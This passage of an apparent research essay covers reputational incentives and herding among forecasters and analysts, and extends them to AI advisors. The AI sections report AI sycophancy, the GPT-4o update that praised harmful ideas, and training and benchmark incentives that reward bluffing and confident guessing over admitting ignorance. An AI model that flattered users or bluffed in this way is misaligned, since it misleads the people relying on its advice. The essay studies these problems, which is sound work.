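| Only if it waits | 30% to 50% |
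| Never | 50% exactly |

If the client learns the result only by waiting and the prior is 55%, an actuary with evidence against delegating thinks delegating is 66% likely to fail. But she expects a reputation of 52% if she endorses it and 48% if she warns against it, the reverse of the first example in this section. Concern for her reputation made her hide good news about the software in that example, and here it makes her hide bad news. Payments to advisors after failures would also have to be reversed, so that they protect advisors who recommended waiting and then saw competitors profit.

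The argument applies to racing when a government can see its rival's progress. If the government holds back and the rival pulls ahead, everyone can see this and ask who gave the advice. If the government races and nothing terrible happens for ten years, nobody can tell how much danger it ran, or whether a slower programme would have been just as secure. So the advice to race goes untested. If instead the rival works in secret and a rushed programme is likely to cause a public accident within months, the advice to hold back goes untested.

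So the direction of the bias depends on what the client does if nobody advises it, how soon the results arrive compared with the next hiring decision, whether anyone can trace them to the advice, and whether competitors' results show what the other choice would have brought. AI failures can be sudden and embarrassing, and one newspaper story about software that refused valid claims would make delegation the option that gets tested again. Quick savings also complicate the argument, because a client who judges the advice after a year may count them as a success and think better of everyone who endorsed delegation, including those who had evidence that it would cause harm later.

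The default has the most effect where opinion is fairly evenly balanced. If people in a trade are 80% sure that delegation is worthwhile, the actuary recommends it anyway, so making adoption the untested option does not change the advice.

A client can often test both recommendations. The insurer could let software settle claims in half its offices, chosen at random, keep its handlers in the rest, and track errors as well as costs for several years. An advisor who knew about this comparison in advance could be honest over the full range of priors in the table's first row. A government deciding whether to race a rival cannot run such a test, because it has to make one choice for the whole country.

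## What analysts, forecasters and laboratory subjects do

Most of the evidence on human advisors comes from stock analysts and economic forecasters, because they publish numbers that researchers can later compare with actual earnings, growth or exchange rates. Consultants rarely leave such a record. For yes-or-no advice, such as whether to delegate, some of the most direct evidence comes from a laboratory experiment.

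### Who loses a job and who moves up

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts of company earnings. They were also more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, those far from the consensus, even among equally accurate analysts. So a newcomer who is wrong is less likely to lose their job if everyone else was wrong too. Scharfstein and Stein's model of shared blame predicts this penalty for boldness, which falls on the analysts whose ability employers know least about.

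Disagreeing with the consensus can help an analyst's career, however, if the disagreement is optimistic. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a high-status brokerage, but that among equally accurate analysts the optimists did better. When an analyst's employer had underwritten the shares she covered, accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more. The same shift happened across the industry during the stock market mania of the late 1990s. Brokerages earn money when clients buy, so they probably reward optimism more because it helps sales than because it makes an analyst look competent.

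Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, classified earnings forecasts as bold or herding and found that the bold ones were more accurate. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had a good record, worked for a large brokerage, had more experience and followed fewer industries. Clement and Tse concluded that bold forecasts contain more of the analyst's private information.

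Yan expects dissent from advisors with good reputations, while Yoon expects it from those with poor ones. Clement and Tse's analysts fit Yan's prediction. But a 2013 review by Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, cites a 2006 study by Clarke and Subramanian in which both the best and the worst past performers were bolder than those in the middle. If that pattern is general, both models are partly right, and advisors with average records stay closest to the consensus.

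Age seems to work in the same direction as experience. Lamont (2002) studied economists who forecast the American economy and found that the older and more established ones made more extreme forecasts. Prendergast and Stole predict the opposite for advisors who revisit a single question, but growth forecasters get a new question every year. Lamont's bold forecasters were less accurate, whereas Clement and Tse's were more accurate. Forecasters can be bold because they have good information or because they want to be noticed, and measuring their distance from the consensus doesn't separate the two.

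### Which side of the forecast the outcome falls on

Herding is hard to detect because researchers can't see whether a forecaster published what she believed. *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) instead compares forecasts with outcomes. An honest forecaster's best guess should be too high half the time and too low half the time, whether it is above or below the consensus. If she shades her forecasts toward the consensus, the outcome will fall beyond her forecast, on the side away from the consensus, more than half the time. If she exaggerates her differences from the consensus, this will happen less than half the time.

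Take the actuary whose trade expects the software to save 10% of costs and whose own evidence points to 20%. Suppose both sources are equally reliable, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Her honest forecast is 15%, and the chance that the actual saving turns out higher than her forecast depends on what she publishes:

| Published forecast | What she is doing | Chance that the saving is higher still |
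|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | Shading toward the consensus | 76% |
| 15% | Reporting her belief | 50% |
| 16.2% | Exaggerating, as in the contest model | 37% |

A researcher who collects thousands of forecasts can estimate this chance from just the forecasts, the consensus at the time of each one and the outcomes, without knowing what evidence the forecasters had.

Bernhardt and colleagues designed the test to handle several problems that had undermined earlier ones. For example, a whole industry may have an unexpectedly bad year, so that earnings fall short of nearly all forecasts. Analysts above the consensus would then appear to be exaggerating, and those below it would appear to be herding. The test averages the two groups, so these distortions largely cancel. It also allows for analysts who share information, news that arrives between forecasts, and companies that report a slightly different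 measure of earnings from the one analysts were forecasting.

At least two studies have found that analysts anti-herd, publishing forecasts further from the consensus than their information justifies. One of them, Chen and Jiang's *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information* (2006), used both a regression and a method based on probabilities. It found that analysts gave their private information too much weight on average, and more so when their forecasts were more favourable than the consensus. This asymmetry fits the career rewards for optimism that Hong and Kubik found.

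Other researchers have concluded that analysts herd. Guedj and Bouchaud (2005) argued that it is a strong sign of herding when forecasts differ little from one another but miss the outcome by widely varying amounts. Marinovic and colleagues reply that honest forecasters with weak evidence would produce the same pattern. A forecaster with little private information should stay close to what everybody already expects, so the forecasts will cluster and may all miss by a lot.

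Buy and sell recommendations may also work differently from earnings forecasts. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010) found that share prices react more strongly to recommendations that are further from the consensus, which they interpreted as a sign of herding. If analysts dislike standing out, one who stands out anyway must have strong evidence, so investors react more. This finding matters for advice like the insurer's, because a buy or sell recommendation is closer to "go ahead" or "don't" than an earnings forecast is. But the evidence is indirect, because it relies on how investors read the analysts' motives.

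### Forecasts of growth, house building and currencies

Economic forecasters also tend to exaggerate, according to several studies. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann applied Bernhardt and colleagues' test to forecasts of housing starts (the number of new homes that builders start) and found anti-herding.

Marinovic and colleagues estimated how much weight forecasters give their own evidence, using 1,318 forecasts of annual growth in US gross national product that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. In their model, forecasters want both to look well informed and to win a contest for accuracy. The forecasters gave their own evidence a weight of 27%, when honest forecasting required 13%. An economist whose evidence pointed to growth 3 points above the general expectation would therefore forecast 0.8 points above it, when an honest forecast would be 0.4 points above it. The formula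 in the previous section gives a weight of 32% for a pure contest.

They also estimated that reputation had a weight of only 0.5% in forecasters' motives, and they could not rule out zero. Even a weight that small would remove some of the exaggeration, because by their formulas a weight of 1.3% would be enough to cancel the contest motive and make forecasts honest.

The estimate is less reliable than one would expect from 1,318 forecasts, because they cover only 33 outcomes and the method treats the observations as independent, which Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The method also treats everything that moved forecasts away from a constant average as private evidence. If that were right, forecasts made in the same year would have had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, but the actual figure was 0.84. Much of what the method counts as private evidence was probably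 news that all the forecasters had read.

Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, avoid this problem by separating private from public information. Forecasters who want to stand out should overweight evidence that only they have and underweight evidence that everybody has, while those who want to blend in should do the opposite. Gemmi and Valchev used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which about 40 forecasters predict American output, prices, interest rates and other figures every quarter. Their main example of public information was the previous round's consensus, which all participants see before they forecast again.

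Individual forecasters overreacted to new information in general and underreacted to the published consensus. They underreacted less to newly released economic data, which is also public but doesn't directly reveal other people's opinions. One would expect this difference if forecasters were trying to distinguish themselves from one another. Gemmi and Valchev ran the same test on the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for internal use and release only five years later, and found no overreaction or underreaction.

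The evidence on currencies is less clear. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a recent working paper from the European Central Bank, studied monthly forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar from 1995 to 2024. An average of 40 to 50 forecasters, mostly at investment banks, covered each currency. The results depended on the test:

- Comparing changes in a person's forecast with its distance from the current consensus indicated herding in 86% of cases.
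- Using the previous consensus instead reduced this to 44%.
- A test based on forecast errors found neither herding nor anti-herding in 51% of cases, and the rest pointed more often to anti-herding.
- Bernhardt and colleagues' test also pointed more often to anti-herding, especially for forecasts further ahead.

In a separate test, forecasters overreacted to new information for one of the nine currencies in their one-month forecasts and for all nine in their six-month forecasts. Allayioti and Garratt conclude that forecasters differ mainly because they hold different views and make different errors, and that on balance the evidence leans toward anti-herding. Their results barely changed when they added many measures of uncertainty to their regressions, from market volatility to geopolitical risk.

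### Why the studies disagree

The drop from 86% to 44% in the currency study illustrates how forecasters can seem to follow one another when they don't. Suppose the dollar falls sharply and every forecaster raises her forecast for the euro. The current consensus already reflects that news, so each forecaster seems to have moved toward the consensus, although she only responded to the same news as the others.

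Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, shows that common tests can indicate herding even when forecasters ignore one another. One cause is noise. If a forecaster's number was too high last month because of a slip or a passing hunch, it will probably be closer to the average this month, and the change looks like a move toward the consensus. Another cause is that people don't update their forecasts every month. Someone who has ignored the news for half a year will move toward the consensus when she updates, because the others have already responded to that news. Clements applied the tests to American forecasts of inflation and output growth from 1981 to 2013 and concluded that the results don't support herding.

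A different problem is that overconfidence looks like a wish to stand out. A forecaster who overrates her evidence will give it too much weight even if she doesn't care about prizes or publicity. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation fits their *Business Week* result equally well. They add that forecasters may start from different beliefs about the economy, in which case the paper's estimate of the exaggeration is too high.

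Gemmi and Valchev argue that their results rule out the usual behavioural models, in which people overreact to all news alike. But a forecaster who trusts her own evidence too much would also overweight private information and neglect public information. The comparison with the Federal Reserve gives some support to incentives as the explanation, since its staff don't compete for clients, but an institution could also be less overconfident because it combines many people's judgments. Chen and Jiang provide better evidence that incentives matter. The analysts they studied exaggerated good news more than bad, whereas analysts who were merely overconfident would exaggerate both equally.

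Some of the disagreement is probably real, because different jobs reward different things. A young analyst risks being fired for a bold forecast. An economist in a newspaper survey may get press coverage if an unusual forecast comes true, and an analyst at a brokerage may get a better job by being more optimistic than her rivals. The subject of the forecast can also matter. Fujiwara, Ichiue and colleagues (2012), in *Financial Markets Forecasts Revisited*, examined monthly Japanese forecasts of share prices and bond yields and found a clear difference in how forecasters behaved in the two markets.

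### Forecasts without names

Anonymity should help to show what forecasters believe, because those who distort forecasts published under their names to impress people have less reason to distort ones that nobody can trace to them. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, identifies participants only by code numbers. Croushore (1993) explained that this anonymity lets economists take extreme positions they believe in without feeling pressure to conform, but also that nobody can hold them accountable for a bad forecast.

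If the anonymous forecasts are honest, herding in public would make named forecasts more alike than anonymous ones, and competition for attention would make them less alike. Marinovic and colleagues found that the anonymous forecasts varied more than those in a named survey. At face value, this suggests that forecasters herd in public, which contradicts the researchers' own *Business Week* estimate. The researchers instead suggest that the anonymous survey may contain even more exaggeration than the named one.

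The comparison fails if the anonymous forecasts aren't honest, and there is good reason to doubt that they are. According to people in the industry, forecasters often send the anonymous survey the numbers they have already prepared for publication, because preparing new ones would take effort and bring no benefit. Some may also worry that the survey's editor would notice if their private and public forecasts differed. Gemmi and Valchev present direct evidence that participants reuse their public forecasts, so they expect public incentives to affect an anonymous survey. The Federal Reserve's internal forecasts are a better benchmark because the Fed prepares them for a different purpose.

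Removing names at the last moment may do little if people formed their opinions, or at least wrote them down, with an audience in mind. An insurer that wants frank advice would do better to promise its consultants confidentiality before they start work.

### An experiment with balls inside balls

In a laboratory, experimenters know what evidence an advisor has because they supply it. Meloso and colleagues used balls with a coloured shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. The core's colour is the state, and the shell's colour is the advisor's private signal. A computer draws a ball from one of two equally likely urns. The shell always matches the core in the informative urn, while in the uninformative urn the shell's colour is unrelated to the core's.

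A "reporter" sees the shell and tells an "evaluator" its colour. The evaluator then sees the core and estimates the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earns one euro multiplied by that estimate, so she gains only by looking well informed. The evaluator earns more for accurate estimates. To keep the game simple, reporters could lie only by calling an orange shell blue. Across all sessions, 94 people played 64 rounds each, with a randomly chosen partner every round.

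In half of the rounds 60% of the cores were blue, and in the other half 80% were. Shells matched cores 75% of the time overall, so in theory honest reporting is possible at 60% but not at 80%. After an orange shell, the chance of a blue core is 33% in the 60% rounds and 57% in the 80% rounds. Blue therefore represents the answer the profession expects, and an honest report of orange represents dissent.

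Once participants had experience with the game, reporters chose the honest strategy 49% of the time at a prior of 60% and 37% of the time at a prior of 80%. The difference is statistically significant and in the direction theory predicts. Individual reporters differed widely, though. About 41% mostly lied at both priors, and 30% were mostly honest at both. Only 15% followed the honest equilibrium, mostly telling the truth at 60% and mostly lying at 80%.

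An early version of the paper highlighted two results that standard theory doesn't predict. One was that many people told the truth even when lying paid better. At 80%, a reporter with an orange shell could expect to earn about 10 cents more per round by calling it blue, but more than a third of strategies were honest. Meloso and colleagues suggest that some people dislike lying.

The other surprise was in how evaluators judged reporters. The table compares their average estimates with those of an ideal evaluator who knew how often reporters actually lied:

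| Report and core | Estimate at 60% | Ideal at 60% | Estimate at 80% | Ideal at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, and the core is blue | 54% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Blue, but the core is orange | 35% | 40% | 30% | 44% |
| Orange, and the core is orange | 59% | 67% | 59% | 67% |
| Orange, but the core is blue | 15% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

When lying is common, evaluators can learn little about a reporter from a wrong "blue", because she may have said it regardless of her evidence. They should therefore have judged wrong blue reports more leniently at 80% than at 60%, but they judged them more harshly. They behaved as if an accurate report were a sign of honesty and an inaccurate one a sign of lying. They were also too generous to people who wrongly reported orange, even though a wrong orange report proves that the ball came from the uninformative urn.

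Both errors made honesty more attractive. With the ideal estimates, a reporter at 80% would have expected to gain about 22 cents by hiding an orange shell, roughly twice what she could actually gain. Lying was still the better strategy at 80%, however, and at 60% telling the truth paid only about 2 cents more than lying.

Meloso and colleagues then replaced the evaluators with computers that always took reports at face value. At a prior of 60%, hiding an orange shell now cost a reporter about 22 cents on average, and honest reporting rose to about 66%. At 80%, it stayed about the same. When the computers instead started out undecided and learned from experience whether to trust reporters, people behaved just as they had with human evaluators. Trust therefore encouraged honesty only when people weren't already confident of the answer.

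Based on these results, Meloso and colleagues recommend relying on experts more when a question is uncertain, and making their past accuracy easy to see. But Marinovic and colleagues cite field evidence from a 1996 study by Olsen, which found more herding when the environment was more uncertain. The two findings needn't conflict, since the experiment changed only how likely each answer was beforehand. Outside the laboratory, uncertainty also makes an analyst's own evidence worse, which gives her good reason to rely on it less.

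### What dissent costs in accuracy

An honest forecaster who has evidence against the consensus should move away from it. Doing so makes her more accurate, but moving too far reduces her accuracy. In the software example, an honest forecast of 15% has a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 3.5 points. Publishing 16.2%, as in the contest, raises this to 3.7. Shading the forecast to 12.5% raises it to 4.3, and repeating the trade's 10% raises it to 6.1. Modest exaggeration therefore reduces accuracy much less than ignoring the evidence does.

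Giving evidence too much weight reduces accuracy more when the evidence is weak. A forecaster who gives her evidence twice the right weight is as inaccurate, on average, as one who ignores it, because both are equally far from the best forecast, in opposite directions. The *Business Week* estimates of 27% and 13% are almost exactly in this ratio. Taken literally, they imply that the average forecaster was no more accurate than if she had predicted average growth every year.

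A client who averages many forecasts can gain from the same exaggeration. Suppose the software will save 20%, and many forecasters have independent evidence that is right on average. If they are honest, each gives half the weight to the trade's 10%, and their average forecast is 15%. If they all exaggerate as in the contest, the average is 16.2%, which is closer to the truth because it depends less on the old consensus and their individual errors still cancel out. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that strategic reporting makes the survey's average forecast 30% to 100% more precise than the average of the participants' true beliefs. It also makes forecasters seem to disagree more than they do, since the estimated spread of their true beliefs is 20% to 80% smaller than the spread of their forecasts.

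*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* reports experiments on a website where people forecast company earnings. The researchers randomly restricted who could see other people's forecasts. Seeing them made individuals more accurate, but it made the group's average less accurate because people used less of their own information. A client with one advisor should therefore want her to take the consensus into account, while a client who plans to average ten advisors' forecasts should want them not to see it.

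### From human advisors to AI

None of these studies tested an AI advisor, and the findings on age and dismissal depend on the advisor having a human career. The 30% of reporters who were honest at both priors may have disliked lying, and whether an AI system has a similar dislike depends on how its developer trained it.

The findings about evaluators apply better to AI advice, because people judge that too. In the experiment, evaluators couldn't work out how often reporters were bluffing, even after dozens of rounds with immediate feedback. A manager who asks an AI system whether to delegate more work usually gets slower and less reliable feedback, so he is unlikely to be better at telling which recommendations depend on the evidence.

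The reuse of public forecasts in an anonymous survey also suggests that hiding the names of the AI systems a client consults would be only a partial remedy. This would keep developers from gaining or losing by a particular answer, but it wouldn't change a system's answers if training had already shaped them to please an audience.

AI advisors are easier to study than human ones in one respect, because researchers can write the private signal into the prompt, much as Meloso and colleagues put a signal on the shell of a ball. They can then ask the same question with different statements about what most experts believe. Field researchers have never been able to do this with analysts. Where an AI system forecasts something that people later observe, researchers can also run Bernhardt and colleagues' test on its record, but advice about delegation or racing often has no observed outcome to test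 against.

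## How user ratings and rankings reward AI advisors

Reputation can affect an AI system's advice through three main channels. Developers train systems on people's ratings of their answers. They compete for places on public rankings and for customers. They also have a brand to protect. The evaluators differ from channel to channel, and so does what they find out:

| Channel | Who evaluates | What they see | Whether they learn if the advice was right |
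|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ratings | Paid raters, and users who compare two answers | One conversation | Almost never |
| Competition: rankings | Often automatic graders with an answer key | The final answer | At once, but only on questions with a known answer |
| Competition: product choice | Users and corporate customers | Their own use of the system | Sometimes, often months later |
| Brand | Journalists, regulators and the public | The few answers that attract attention | When a failure is visible |

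Ratings shape AI advisors most directly through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the system until its answers score well with the reward model. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the raters are typically crowdsourced workers and that ChatGPT also asks ordinary users to choose between two responses.

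Suppose one of these raters spends a few minutes reading two answers to the insurer's question about claims software, then picks one. She never learns whether the software would have settled claims well, so she can judge the answers only by her own beliefs and the quality of the writing. As Gentzkow and Shapiro showed for newspapers, evaluators who never learn whether the advice was right give an advisor the strongest reason to agree with them.

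Training can also magnify a small bias. If 55% of raters prefer the more confident of two otherwise equal answers, the reward model learns to score the confident one slightly higher every time. If a developer then trains a system hard to maximize that score, it may sound confident almost always.

Developers choose their raters in different ways. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic's researchers in 2022 mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They chose these workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and, unlike OpenAI's researchers, did not filter them by agreement. Raters selected for agreement presumably share more beliefs, which would give the system a clearer expected answer to aim for.

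### Choosing between an informed chatbot and a bluffing one

Hörner and Onuchic show that a judge who compares two answers can, in principle, avoid rewarding the safe answer. In their model, the judge doesn't know which of the two chatbots has the facts, and each chatbot's goal is to be picked.

To apply their model to the insurer, suppose the software could save anything from 0% to 40% of costs, with every figure equally likely. The manager has a rough estimate that is off by up to 10 points in either direction (a noise level of 0.5 in the model's units), so she can rule out any answer more than 10 points from it. The informed chatbot's answer is true, so it is always within that range. If the other chatbot's answer is outside the range, she knows which one to pick. If both answers are within it, she has no reason to think either chatbot is more likely to be the informed one.

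If she tosses a coin in that case, the uninformed chatbot has the familiar incentive to stay close to the prior. Its best answer is 20%, the middle of the range, which survives half the time, while an answer of 0% or 40% survives only a quarter of the time.

Bluffing can also make an informed chatbot less honest. Once the manager notices that bluffers say 20%, she will distrust answers near 20%, so an informed chatbot may have a reason to give a different answer even when 20% is correct.

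She can remove the pull by favouring the more extreme of two plausible answers. Here "extreme" means far from what she would have expected, so the term has nothing to do with strong language or radical politics. By Hörner and Onuchic's formulas, the uninformed chatbot's prospects are:

| What it claims | Chance that the claim is plausible to her | Chance of being picked, with a coin toss | Chance of winning if plausible, with the premium | Chance of being picked, with the premium |
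|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 25% | 42% | 21% |
| 10% or 30% | 44% | 22% | 48% | 21% |
| 0% or 40% | 25% | 12.5% | 83% | 21% |

With the premium, an uninformed chatbot does equally well whatever it claims, so it loses nothing by spreading its claims evenly over the whole range, just as true answers are spread. Middling answers are then no more suspect than others, so the informed chatbot can report them safely.

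Several tie-breaking rules produce this result. Under one, the manager picks the plausible answer further from 20% with a probability that rises with its distance from 20%. The probability is about 50% for an answer close to 20%, 63% for 10% or 30%, and 83% for an answer at the end of the range. Favoring the more distant answer doesn't make her worse off, because she does so only when she thinks the two chatbots are equally likely to be the informed one.

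The informed chatbot would not benefit from exaggerating to get the premium too. Suppose the true saving is 20%. If the chatbot reports 20%, the manager picks it 71% of the time. If it reports 40%, she almost never finds its answer plausible, and it would win at most half the time even if she chose it whenever both answers looked wrong. Hörner and Onuchic prove that smaller exaggerations don't help either.

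In this equilibrium the manager picks the wrong chatbot 21% of the time. She learns the true figure for certain 58% of the time, and otherwise she is left with two equally likely figures. No other procedure, including an elaborate debate between the chatbots, would let her identify the informed one more often. If her own estimate is never off by more than 5 points, letting one chatbot see the other's answer before replying makes her worse off.

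### What the result depends on

Ottaviani and Sørensen found that full honesty nearly always fails. Hörner and Onuchic get a different result because their judge makes a choice instead of just forming an opinion. If each chatbot's reward were the judge's estimate of the probability that it was informed, two plausible answers would have to earn the same reward, and the chatbots would again be drawn toward the middle. Even when the judge makes a choice, honesty is only one possible outcome, because there is also an equilibrium in which both chatbots give meaningless answers and she picks at random.

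The judge also needs some knowledge of her own. If her estimate could be off by 20 points instead of 10, she would pick the wrong chatbot a third of the time and learn the truth only a third of the time. If it were never off by more than 5, she would pick the wrong chatbot 11% of the time and learn the truth 77% of the time. In the model, her knowledge is imprecise but never misleading. A rater who is sure that software can't save more than 10% would reject the true answer and reward the bluff. On questions like whether a government should race a rival, few raters can make even a rough estimate of their own.

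In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether raters' choices express settled judgments, since people often form an opinion only when asked for one. For 18.6% of prompts in two datasets of the kind developers use for training, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Judging harm differs from judging expertise, but raters this inconsistent are unlikely to break ties as carefully as the model requires.

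Hörner and Onuchic show that the better-informed of two chatbots can still report honestly when its information is imperfect, as long as the other's information is only a degraded version of it. This condition would hold for two copies of the same system if only one had access to the insurer's records. It may not hold for systems from competing developers, because each may know something the other doesn't. If their evidence is independent, the proof no longer works. Preference training commonly compares two answers from the same model, so neither answer comes from a better-informed speaker.

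The hardest assumption to accept is that raters will choose this tie-break. The manager applies it when she is indifferent between the two answers, so nothing stops her from choosing the one she finds more comfortable. Hörner and Onuchic cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that responses matching users' beliefs do better in human preference data, which is the opposite of the premium.

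A developer could include the premium in its instructions to raters, for example by telling them to choose the more surprising answer if they are undecided and both seem possible. In a trade that favours delegation, undecided raters would then choose the answer that warns against delegating. But the premium has to be the right size, because if raters favoured surprising answers too strongly, bluffers would start giving them.

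The model also predicts how chatbots behave when one has a better reputation. Suppose the manager thinks the first chatbot is twice as likely as the second to be the informed one. If the first is actually uninformed, it claims only savings between 10% and 30%, while an uninformed second chatbot still uses the whole range. So an uninformed chatbot that is established should make safer mistakes than an unknown competitor. Researchers could test this by giving systems the same questions and changing the name that raters see.

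### What raters and users reward in practice

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines AI sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a system exploits quirks of its evaluators to look better without giving better answers. Recent experiments consistently show that current systems are sycophantic, but their results differ on how much users reward sycophancy.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, and others discussed it with nobody. The AI advisor affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. This is a fairer comparison than an earlier one that used human replies from Reddit, where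 people like to argue.

People rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisors, and its advice as more convincing. They also noticed that it agreed with them more. People who saw their advisor, human or AI, as agreeable tended to see it as less manipulative, but this correlation doesn't prove that agreement won their trust. The AI also wrote about eight times as many words, gave more facts, and explained its recommendations more often. The advice had no statistically significant effect on donations, which averaged £26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice.

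Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran a larger experiment with 1,510 Americans and 30 decisions, from investing money to guessing a company's earnings. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. Of the arguments the chatbot raised for or against the participant's leaning, 62% supported it.

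Even so, the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings. Without the chatbot, participants who leaned in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart, and talking to it narrowed this gap by about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the gap to widen. The two explain the result by suggesting that people have already thought of the reasons for their own leaning, so the few opposing reasons influence them more. Consistent with this, the chatbot made participants more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

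Some participants talked to a version of the chatbot instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The share of supporting arguments rose to 77%, and the helpful effect almost disappeared. On five-point scales, participants rated this more flattering version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny. The experiment also had no version that flattered people less than usual, so it can't show whether users would prefer a blunter advisor. Users may already be getting about as much agreement as they want.

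This result counts against the fear that competition for customers will make AI advisors ever more agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones, but none was as one-sided as the version with the extra instruction. The researchers found no clear upward trend in one-sidedness since 2024.

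The evidence on confidence is weaker. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues from earlier research, without new data, that raters penalize answers that admit uncertainty and often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to a hedged one that is accurate. Neither of the two experiments varied how confident the chatbot sounded. They also provide little evidence on whether ratings reward dissent, because the advisors almost never dissented. In the donation study, none of the AI advisors and only 3% of the human advisors openly challenged what the person wanted to do.

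### The update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on this kind of feedback. The updated model praised almost any idea users proposed, including impractical and even harmful ones (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

In a longer account the following week, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also made other changes, such as to how the system used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the system more sycophantic. According to passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

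Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". But the company had also given the update to a small number of users, whose reactions compared well with those of other users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article on the episode, reports that these results persuaded OpenAI to release the update. It adds that the company had told its testers to look at tone and style but had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy.

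People who used the flattering version for a short time approved of it, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly disliked extra flattery. The two results are compatible. OpenAI changed several things at once, and users may have liked the other changes. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were also making specific decisions, mostly for money, so a chatbot that only encouraged them wasn't much use. Many ChatGPT conversations don't end with a test of the advice, and a user who has just shared a business idea may well press thumbs-up for praise.

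The timing of ratings probably matters too, because users rate advice before they have acted on it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would bring the evaluation closer to the outcome. An insurer asked a year later would know more about the advice than on the day it received it, but might credit or blame the AI for things that had other causes.

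### Agreeing with the user and agreeing with the consensus

An AI advisor that agrees with its user and one that agrees with the consensus give the same advice when the user shares the consensus. Their advice differs when, for example, a cautious manager works in a trade that is enthusiastic about automation. The advisor that agrees with its user would tell her to wait, and the one that agrees with the consensus would tell her to delegate. If she were enthusiastic and her trade sceptical, each would give the opposite advice.

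Training on ratings can teach an AI advisor both to follow the consensus and to agree with the user. Suppose 80% of raters think it is better to delegate than to wait, and each prefers the answer that matches his own belief. If a question gives no hint of the rater's opinion, "delegate" wins 80% of the comparisons, and training pushes the advisor toward the majority view. If the rater first mentions doubts about delegating, "wait" wins, and training pushes the advisor toward the user's view. An advisor trained on both kinds of conversation may follow the consensus until the user reveals an opinion, and then follow the user.

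When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision directly to the model, without a participant, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost exactly what the human advisors suggested. Maier and colleagues attribute the difference to the model accommodating the user's perspective. A government that tested an AI system's views on racing with a bare question might therefore get a different answer from the one its officials get after explaining what they have in mind.

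Most research on sycophancy concerns agreement with the user. Conlon and Schwardmann varied the user's leaning in the opening messages but didn't include what most experts thought, so their results can't show whether the chatbots followed a consensus. To distinguish agreeing with the user from following a consensus, researchers would have to vary the user's opinion, the experts' opinion and the evidence independently.

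AI advisors create different risks depending on whether they follow their users or a consensus. Those that follow their users give cautious clients cautious advice and bold clients bold advice. Each client hears more reasons for what it was already planning, but the advisors don't push everyone in the same direction. Those that follow a consensus give every client the same advice, and when an industry is enthusiastic, that advice is to go ahead.

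### Grading that rewards a guess over an admission of ignorance

Public rankings have an advantage over raters because their graders usually know the right answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the rankings still encourage bluffing because of how they award points. To illustrate hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement, they asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

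Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine graded answers this way. The tenth gave partial credit for admitting ignorance, but possibly less than for a passable answer containing a false claim.

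Suppose two systems each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. On the other 30, a guess would be right one time in five. The system that admits ignorance scores 70, and the one that guesses scores 76 and ranks higher. A developer who wants to top the ranking has a reason to train its system to guess, even if its customers would prefer one that admits ignorance.

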